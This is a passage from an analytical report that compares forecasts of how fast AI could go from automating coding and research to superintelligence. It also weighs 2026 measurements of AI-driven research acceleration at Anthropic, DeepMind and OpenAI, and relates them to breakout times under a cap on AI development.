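| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 and 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 and 2,000 | 0.16 years |

In the first row, the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 as the work proceeds, so four years of work takes between two months (4/25 of a year) and nearly ten months (4/5 of a year). If the multiplier climbs by the same percentage for each unit of progress, the breakout integral gives 4 / (5 × ln 5) × (1 − 1/5), which is 0.40 years, or almost five months. Including the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR lowers the median to about 0.34 years, compared with 0.3 in the published simulation.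 The same integral reproduces the other two rows.

The four-year estimate comes from a list of cases. In the easiest, the coder already has the research skills it needs. In the next, which gets a 25% probability, it lacks some skills that engineers could teach it with new training exercises, which would take humans alone about two years. Two further cases get 30% each and take about five years. In one, the new training needs much more computation. In the other, the gap is a scientific problem that requires new methods.

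The multiplier of 5 is also a guess built from smaller guesses. A superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore list ways to get more out of the same chips. For example, concentrating the chips on the most important project might speed research up by 1.5 to 3 times, and catching bugs before they ruin an experiment might speed it up by 1.2 to 2 times. Multiplying their estimates gives 5.8, which they round down to 5.

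The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for a SAR. The authors thought this was too high and relied instead on two methods based on surveys, which gave 26 and 24. The surveys were small, with eight, six and five respondents. The authors acknowledge that the implausible 417 also casts some doubt on the multiplier of 5.

The estimate of the second gap is based on diminishing returns. Suppose that AI matches the median researcher at a leading company after the field has put in ten years of research at its 2025 pace, and that humans alone would need another five years to reach SAR. That step increases total effort by 50%. The next gap is by definition twice as large, so total effort has to grow by 50% two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years. But if the earlier step takes ten years instead of five, the next takes 60, so doubling the first estimate roughly triples the second.

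In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They thought this unavoidable because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively". The professional forecasters they had asked for separate estimates considered two gaps and expected both to take longer, with medians of 0.55 years and one year respectively.

The median time from superhuman coder to ASI is about a year, but the 80% interval for the arrival of ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100. All of that spread comes from uncertainty about the human-only durations. For lack of time, the multipliers were treated as known exactly, so the real uncertainty is greater.

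A common objection to multipliers in the hundreds is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a task that AI cannot speed up takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this holds only if researchers keep doing the same work. If an AI chose experiments that were twice as informative, research would advance twice as fast even if every experiment took as long as before. In their survey, respondents estimated that a company whose researchers all chose experiments as well as its best do would progress about three times as fast as one where they all chose at the median level. That supports a gain of a few times within the human range, but multipliers of 250 and 2,000 assume that the gains continue far beyond that range.

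### How many years of progress fit into one

Davidson returned to the subject in August 2025, in a paper with Tom Houlden for the research organisation Forethought. They start with AI that has fully automated AI research, hold the number of chips fixed, and ask how much progress the software loop produces before it runs down. They do not simulate named milestones. For concreteness, they suppose that the AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast.

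The first input is how much that AI speeds up software progress. When five researchers from leading AI companies were asked directly, their answers implied a tenfold speed-up. When they estimated each source of improvement separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. *AI 2027*'s survey about working with fewer chips gave an estimate of 21-fold.

A simple economic formula gave a 15-fold speedup in software progress. In this formula, researchers account for half of progress and experiments for the other half, so thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by the square root of 30, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only another 2.8, because some of their work overlaps. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

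The second input, the returns parameter r, has the best evidence of the three, but most of the steps from that evidence to the final figure are judgement calls.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Growth in the efficiency of image-recognition software, compared with growth in the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable, which is worth about as much again | 2.8 |
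| Add improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains by moving to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The first figure comes from the research group Epoch AI. The fifth step multiplies r by 9/16, because efficiency in image recognition doubled every nine months in Epoch AI's data but every 16 months in an OpenAI study that held performance fixed. The last step allows for the fall in r as software nears its limits, and assumes that software will get about a thousand times closer to them by 2030.

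The final r is close to the starting value only because the upward and downward adjustments happen to be similar in size. In the second step, Davidson and Houlden multiplied by 2, a value between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. With the later steps unchanged, 1.7 would make the final r about 1.0, the boundary between progress speeding up and slowing down, and 2.5 would make it 1.5. Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software also fall on both sides of the boundary, from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for automated problem solvers. Davidson and Houlden's simulations use a range from a third of their median to three times it, or 0.4 to 3.6.

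The third input is how far software can still improve. A human brain uses roughly 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning. The paper assumes that training the first AI to automate AI research takes about 10^28 operations, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a ten-thousandfold improvement. It allows for improvements from a hundredfold to a millionfold.

They then estimate how far the brain itself is from the limit. People spend few of their waking hours studying anything relevant to AI research, much of their material is badly presented, and they do not live long enough to learn all that their brains could hold. Adding up such inefficiencies gave 4 to 14 more factors of ten, but they cut the top figure to 10 because it seemed extreme and some items might overlap. This brings their total to 6 to 16 factors of ten, an input they call a massive remaining uncertainty. By default, Epoch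 AI's economic model, GATE, caps software at four factors of ten above today's level, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low.

The authors estimate that software has recently doubled every three months. In the simulation with every input at its median, an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to about 11 days. Each of the next few takes slightly less time, down to about ten days. After about seven doublings, r drops below 1 and the pace begins to fall. By the end of the year, software has doubled about 26 times, and the last doubling took more than a month.

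Davidson and Houlden convert such numbers into years of total AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024. Going from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT took three years, and going from there to OpenAI's o3 took another three. They attribute half of total AI progress to software and half to more computing power, so matching three years of it with software alone requires six years' worth of software gains, or 24 doublings. The median run barely reaches 24 doublings in a year. The odds across all their simulations were as follows.

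| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

According to the paper, 30 years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach to AI, which the model leaves out. In another version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. This version raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%, but the paper attributes the increase to the higher values this version uses for r and for the room left to improve.

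This model can be compared only roughly with *AI 2027*. Davidson and Houlden put a superintelligent AI researcher about six years of progress above their starting point, and ASI perhaps four years above that. On these estimates, they give about a 20% chance of reaching ASI within a year. *AI 2027*'s median is close to the fast end of their range.

### Coding, research taste and experiments

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, replaced its *AI 2027* model in December 2025. In the earlier one, the authors estimated each multiplier separately. In the AI Futures Model the multiplier comes out of a simulated company, in which each part of research affects the others:

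1. The effective compute behind the best AI determines what share of coding tasks it can do. The share rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.
2. Human and AI coders divide the work. Progress on one task makes up poorly for delay on another, so the tasks AI can't do hold the rest back. Having many coders work in parallel also brings diminishing returns. A hundred times as much coding labour is worth only about ten times as much speed.
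3. Coding labour and chips together determine how many experiments the company can run. If it adds coders but no chips, experiments soon become the bottleneck.
4. Research taste determines how much each experiment is worth. Top researchers get about 3.7 times as much from an experiment as median ones. AI first replaces the researchers with the worst taste, so it has little effect until it overtakes most of them.
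5. Experiments multiplied by taste give research effort, which makes software more efficient. Each gain is harder to find than the last.
6. More efficient software and more training chips raise effective compute, and the loop returns to the first step.

The loop passes through an early milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Most of the acceleration before this milestone comes from AI writing code. After that, further coding help adds less because experiments are the bottleneck, and the speed of progress depends mainly on research taste and chips.

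The AI Futures Project compared its new model with the old one in a scenario where AI has automated all AI research, the number of chips is fixed, and only the AI's taste keeps improving. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the new model, each takes 1.2 times as long, so progress slows down. This corresponds to an r of about 0.8 by the formula 2^(1/r − 1). But the doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*.

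*Takeoff Forecast* put r at 4, but the AI Futures Project later found that its simulation had effectively used 2.77 and 1.56 at different points. The new figure is lower mainly because the group used a different method to estimate how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how fast AI had moved from the bottom to the top of the human range on other skills.

This partly retreated from an earlier argument with the sceptics. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had argued in an Epoch AI essay that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. They thought that even if r began above 1, software would improve less than tenfold before the explosion ended. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered in April 2025 that the usual estimates of r measure how much less computation a new algorithm needs to match an old result. These estimates leave out abilities that the old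 algorithm could not reach with any amount of computation, much as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for a billion years and still lose to the best engines. Davidson and Houlden double r to account for such abilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a factor of two was too small. In their new model's median case, they agree with the sceptics that better taste alone would not keep progress accelerating.

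The new model still produces fast takeoffs, because it lets the supply of chips grow. In 38% of its simulations, AI got from superhuman coder to ASI as fast as in *AI 2027*'s median. With Lifland's inputs, the median simulation took five years from Automated Coder to ASI. When the model was released, Lifland's own median estimate was two years and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. Their estimates were shorter than the model's partly because it leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in expanding the economy that pays for them.

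Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that new evidence moved his median date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the interval between the two milestones hardly changed. Most of the new evidence concerned coding, which mainly determines when a takeoff starts. Kokotajlo had written in December that he expected little evidence about the speed of takeoff in the coming year, and that disputes over how to model it mattered more.

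In summer 2026 the AI Futures Project added training runs to the simulation. A better algorithm no longer improves the company's AI immediately, so the model now has a generation time. The change made takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the update, thought that research would also have other steps that nobody can rush, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between Automated Coder and TED-AI. In most simulations he also set a maximum of two, five or ten years, to account for AI helping to make more chips.

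The same update raised Lifland's estimate of how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Kokotajlo's estimate is 3. The time from Automated Coder to ASI is very sensitive to this rate. The December version had estimated the rate by analogy with other skills, and the increase drew on a forthcoming test of research taste itself by P-Zero Research.

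### A simpler model as a check

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of the AI testing organisation METR argued that the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters made it hard to understand and too sensitive to some of its assumptions. His main example was the model's use of the time horizon, METR's measure of coding ability, to predict the date of Automated Coder. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Changing one parameter, which determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049.

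METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters instead, and no time horizons. AI can do a share f of research tasks, and people spend all their time on the rest. If AI does half the tasks, the same people can get twice as much work done, and at 99% they can get a hundred times as much done. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it. Research also depends on chips, and the model gives labour a small weight. With the published range of weights, a hundredfold gain in labour makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times faster if the number of chips stays the same.

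Kwa chose these assumptions to be conservative, and they rule out growth faster than exponential unless chips or staff grow faster than exponentially. The median simulation still reached 99% automation in late 2032, and most simulations produced 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, since the company keeps adding chips and people as well as AI. The date depended most on how quickly software gains get harder to find and how much more capable AI must be to automate each further share of the work.

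In the summer update, the AI Futures Project accepted that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for predicting Automated Coder. It now gives the most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and found that three methods gave similar dates. This answers much of the criticism about the date of Automated Coder, but doesn't address the interval after it. METR's model can't be used to check that interval because it doesn't include research taste. Kwa wrote that if superhuman taste makes research many times more efficient, AI could advance faster than his model predicts.

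### Which inputs drive the spread

| Model | What it estimates | Middle result | Chips | Most influential inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 framework | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | About 3 years | Growing | How much training AGI takes, and how far below it the 20% level is |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Time from superhuman coder to ASI | About 1 year | Fixed | How long humans alone would need |
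| Davidson and Houlden | Progress in a year after AI automates AI research | A little over 3 years' worth | Fixed | The first speed-up, r, and the distance to the limits of software |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Time from Automated Coder to ASI | 5 years, with Lifland's inputs | Growing | How fast research taste improves |

In Davidson and Houlden's model, the first speed-up is the simplest of these inputs. Halving it doubles the length of every stage. The value of r and the distance to the limits determine whether there is enough progress for a breakout, so a government that knew the first speed-up exactly would still not know whether an explosion would end just short of superintelligence or well beyond it.

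The models also handle uncertainty differently, so the widths of their ranges are not comparable. *AI 2027* uses a single number for each multiplier, whereas Davidson and Houlden vary the first speed-up by a factor of 16. If *AI 2027* had varied its multipliers by as much, a median gap of four months could have ranged from one month to 16.

Some of the agreement between models comes from shared evidence. Davidson and Houlden's estimates of the first speed-up draw on *AI 2027*'s survey and its list of possible gains, and both teams use the same interviews with five AI researchers. If those researchers misjudged how much a company could do with a fixed number of chips, both models are wrong in the same direction. Kokotajlo and Lifland also worked on the AI Futures Model, though it has a different structure and its median is less aggressive.

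All the models simplify the supply of data. Lifland points out that the AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. He expects that modelling data properly would lengthen the forecasts somewhat, at least where AI-generated training data is a poor substitute for real data. Davidson and Houlden note a related risk in their own model, which is that making good data may use up a large share of the chips.

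### Which intervals could serve as a breakout time

The closest figures for a cap at AI that can do all of AI research are the nine months between the median dates for SAR and ASI in *AI 2027*, and Davidson and Houlden's roughly 20% chance of ASI within a year. Davidson's 2023 guess of under a year from AGI to superintelligence fits a cap at human-level AI in the broad sense. For a cap at coding ability, the relevant intervals are those that start from the superhuman coder or the Automated Coder. The superhuman coder is harder to build, so its interval should be shorter.

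Davidson's main interval begins much lower, with AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work, and ends at AGI. That interval could serve as the breakout time for a strict cap if AGI itself were the dangerous level. If the dangerous level were superintelligence, one would have to add the time from AGI to superintelligence. METR's model starts from the AI of early 2026 and reaches 99% automation almost seven years later. That would be a breakout time only for a cap at the level of early 2026, and only if the violator could add chips and staff as fast as the model assumes.

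The other intervals also assume far more chips than a covert project would have. *AI 2027* and Davidson and Houlden hold the number of chips fixed, as it might be for a violator cut off from new supplies, but they set it at a leading company's level. *AI 2027* gives its company 10 million H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that researchers with a tenth of the chips would work at about 40% of their former speed. At that speed, a year-long takeoff would last two and a half years. It would last even longer because the project could also run fewer AI researchers.

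A cap could also change the starting conditions. *AI 2027*'s interval assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, and in the AI Futures Model, simulations with earlier arrivals tended to have faster takeoffs. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder that year, 35% had doublings that shortened faster than in *AI 2027*, compared with 17% of all simulations. A cap that held for a decade would make an early arrival impossible, which seems to point to a slower breakout. But Kokotajlo suspects that a late arrival would lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would have accumulated vast numbers of chips by then. His argument would also apply to a cap that limits AI but lets companies keep buying chips.

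## Measurements inside AI companies and the dates extrapolated from them

Forecasters need a value for the progress multiplier to simulate AI progress. Until late 2026, they based it mostly on small surveys and their own judgement. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate based on one company's internal records. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for SAR forward, with Kokotajlo's moving by about a year.

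### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to roughly two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the report. They also saw scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

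METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely performance on those tasks tracks real-world ability.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, a pace of about two years of Anthropic's earlier progress per year. Bot Mutiny reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 from other ways of doing the analysis. Part of the result depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when unreleased models were added.

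METR also guessed that AI's help with research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought that something other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

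Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. Seeing the redacted evidence did not settle everything for METR either, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

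Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version.

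Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company meets when its progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed it. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

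### Other explanations for the doubling

Some of the doubling may have come from a larger model. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models. With that jump included, a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the remaining points quite well. METR had already ruled out a jump with no change of slope, so on this reading the acceleration is real but smaller than a doubling.

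Another possible explanation is a change in training methods. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores on the public index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Companies train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for successful answers. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup at the time, because they were not good enough. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have made the same change a year later.

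When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Part of the explanation may also be that OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 had already raised the industry's baseline, which would make the later change look smaller. OpenAI's faster pace lasted after 2024 too, so the persistence of Anthropic's faster pace isn't by itself evidence that AI is helping. METR's case for the 80% must therefore depend on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

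*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) proposes a third cause, which is faster growth in the computation used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but not for experiments, and it did not verify how Anthropic divides its computing power. If computation for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would run 1.24 times as fast without any further help from AI, according to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A company whose researchers are becoming more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

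This difference affects breakout time because a covert project with a copy of Anthropic's best model would gain the researchers' speed-up but not the additional chips for experiments.

### Why researchers must speed up far more than progress does

AI helps mostly by doing researchers' work, and that work is only one of the things that drive progress. Cotra estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI progress as a whole to double in speed:

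1. Progress comes from more training computation and from better software. If each contributes half and computation keeps to its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
2. Better software comes from research labour and from experiments. Cotra weights them equally, as Davidson and Houlden's simple formula did, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or by 4 to 9 times.
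3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To hold the new pace for months, the help from AI has to keep growing, so Cotra puts today's requirement at around 10, with wide uncertainty.

Forecasters call the speed-up of researchers' work "labour uplift". An uplift of 10 means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, including meetings and thinking. This is worth more than nine additional colleagues, because their work would partly overlap. The direct evidence on the size of the uplift is inconsistent.

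| Evidence | Labour uplift |
|---|---|
| Informal polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 |
| Cotra's estimate of what a doubling of progress requires | About 10 |
| METR's survey of AI users, published in May 2026 | 3 in speed, 1.4 to 2 in the value of work |
| Code merged at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | More than 2 |
| Trade-offs stated by OpenAI researchers | About 1.3, compared with using an older model |

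The top figure is weak because it comes from an emoji poll in a chat program, in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much the latest model sped up their own work. METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size and framing. In METR's (2026) own survey, respondents reported a larger gain in speed than in the value of what they produced, which shows how much the wording of the question matters.

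The figure from merged code comes from Kwa (2026), who stresses that others at METR disagree with it. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If each line is as good and as concise as before, all of Kwa's economic models imply an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone.

Tadepalli tests the high figures by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. Tadepalli reasons that speed grows only with about the square root of headcount, so a sevenfold speed-up is worth 49 times as many people. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing the AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that trade. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already judged even a fourfold uplift very unlikely.

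OpenAI put this kind of question to its own researchers. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies an uplift of about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that this would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The comparison is a little unfair because the question leaves out the contribution of GPT-5.2, which was already useful. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher, but that alone would not close the gap between 1.3 and 10. Either Anthropic's researchers get far more from AI than OpenAI's do, or AI accounts for much less than 80% of Anthropic's acceleration.

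### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind, the other leading company to report on the question, said it had found no significant speed-up (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but most code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

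A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, gave a different account in an interview, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Both accounts can be true. Kavukcuoglu was speaking later, about recent gains, whereas the index covers a longer period. Ideas also get harder to find, so AI could be doing a good deal of work that only keeps progress from slowing, and the index would rise steadily when it would otherwise have flattened. But an executive promoting new models has a motive to credit them, whereas the October report contains measurements.

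Tadepalli also infers from DeepMind's products that strong internal AI was not yet decisive. In the six months to late November, DeepMind's public models went from far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic to competitive with them. If strong internal AI were already decisive, a company with weaker internal AI should have fallen further behind. Public rankings are only a rough guide to internal AI, since the leaders may have held back more of their best models.

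### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of record in November 2026. Companies first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is low if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. Log-perplexity is another name for this loss, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale.

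Pachocki gave loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI code kept out of their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computation, would have suggested a slowdown.

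The sevenfold figure owes much to the small improvement it is measured against, so the later improvement need not have been extraordinary. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, but nearly all of the gain came from later stages of training.

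gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human work and then used chips it had not been able to use well before. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default.

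The measurements may also be imperfect. OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for this. Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

### Whether the companies are measuring the same thing

METR's doubling describes models that have finished every stage of training, and DeepMind's steady index appears to as well, but OpenAI's loss describes only the first stage, pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows how far loss and capability can diverge. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan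 (2026), makes the same point about loss while publishing Anthropic's own curve.

The two kinds of measure give different results even for OpenAI. In 2026 its models' loss breaks sharply from the earlier trend, while capability indices, including the Epoch index, show no such break. METR researchers suggested a reason on 5 December, in a note reported by Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example when reasoning through a long problem, and a measure of single predictions would not capture these differences. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has vetted the note less than its usual reports.

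The baselines differ as well. METR compares Anthropic's pace with the company's own pace up to October 2025, DeepMind compares itself with its own trend, and the OpenAI calculation starts in 2022. So a figure of 2 at one company and 7 at another does not mean the second is accelerating more. None of these figures is a progress multiplier, because they include gains from chips, staff and human ideas. Only METR estimated AI's share of the acceleration, and forecasters have mostly worked from its estimate.

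### Six routes to a date for SAR

The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November converts METR's figures into a progress multiplier. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the multiplier is about 1.7 if progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the acceleration. This is close to 2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. The same conversion gives multipliers of about 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3. A multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

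The group then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways, most of them much simpler than the AI Futures Model.

| Method | Input | Assumption | SAR date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent, faster pace of AI progress | AI's research taste keeps improving at that pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Uplift reported by staff | It keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
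| Automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | The trend continues, with no further acceleration | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of the Epoch index | The factor by which each additional point raises the speed-up of software research | That factor keeps rising in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | A simplified growth model | A software intelligence explosion happens and produces superintelligence in about a year | Some time in 2027 |
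| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | The model's structure and ranges are right | February 2027 |

The two months in the first row differ because only one includes the group's uncertainty about the model's parameters. In the fourth row, the December date assumes that the staff's reports of uplift are accurate. The July date assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, so the whole speed-up happened within twelve months. That makes the recent rise steeper and the extrapolated date earlier.

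Several of these methods underestimate the speed of progress, because the extrapolations of taste, uplift and automation levels all leave out the feedback from better AI to further research. Lifland and colleagues also think labour uplift may grow faster than exponentially. In the other direction, people may exaggerate their own uplift when they report it, which would affect the second row and the December date in the fourth.

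The agreement among the dates is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all of the inputs describe one company over one year, and come from METR's assessment or Anthropic's own surveys and graphs. If Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from a late switch to reinforcement learning, most of the dates would move later.

After weighing these results, all the contributors forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence supports only the SAR forecast. METR studied the automation of AI research, and people who expect a slow transition usually argue that the obstacle comes later, when AI needs data from fields where it cannot easily check its work.

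These dates imply a breakout time to SAR from a cap at the level of Anthropic's best AI in November 2026. For an actor with a leading company's chips and staff, it would be three months by the filtered model and about 20 months by the slowest extrapolation. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of SAR by the end of 2028, which implied more than two years from the same level.

### Why one more data point slowed the forecast

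February 2027 is the median of the simulations that pass one test, a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026. When Lifland and colleagues added a second test, a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast for SAR moved later.

This happens because the May figure removes the simulations that rose most steeply. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but simulations selected only for November had typically risen even faster, from a lower starting point. They were still speeding up steeply when they reached 1.7, and they arrived at SAR soon after.

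A simple extrapolation shows how much can depend on such a point. AI's addition to the pace of research, the multiplier minus one, grew 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 in May to 0.7. If it keeps growing at that rate, the multiplier reaches 9.6 in November 2027. If the true multiplier in May was 1.3 instead of 1.2, the same method gives 4.8. If the multiplier instead rises in a straight line through 1.2 and 1.7, it reaches only 2.7. METR's range for the later measurement is much wider than the 0.1 change that halves the first forecast, and nobody has a long series of measurements to average the errors out.

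### What the August forecast missed

The AI Futures Project had published its previous update less than three months before the November one. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a multiplier of 1.7 or more in November.

In the model, a shortage of chips for experiments soon limits the gain from faster coding, so a simulation usually reaches 1.7 by November only if its AI has considerable research taste. In the median simulation that passes the filter, AI already matched the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. AI improved that quickly in few of the August simulations.

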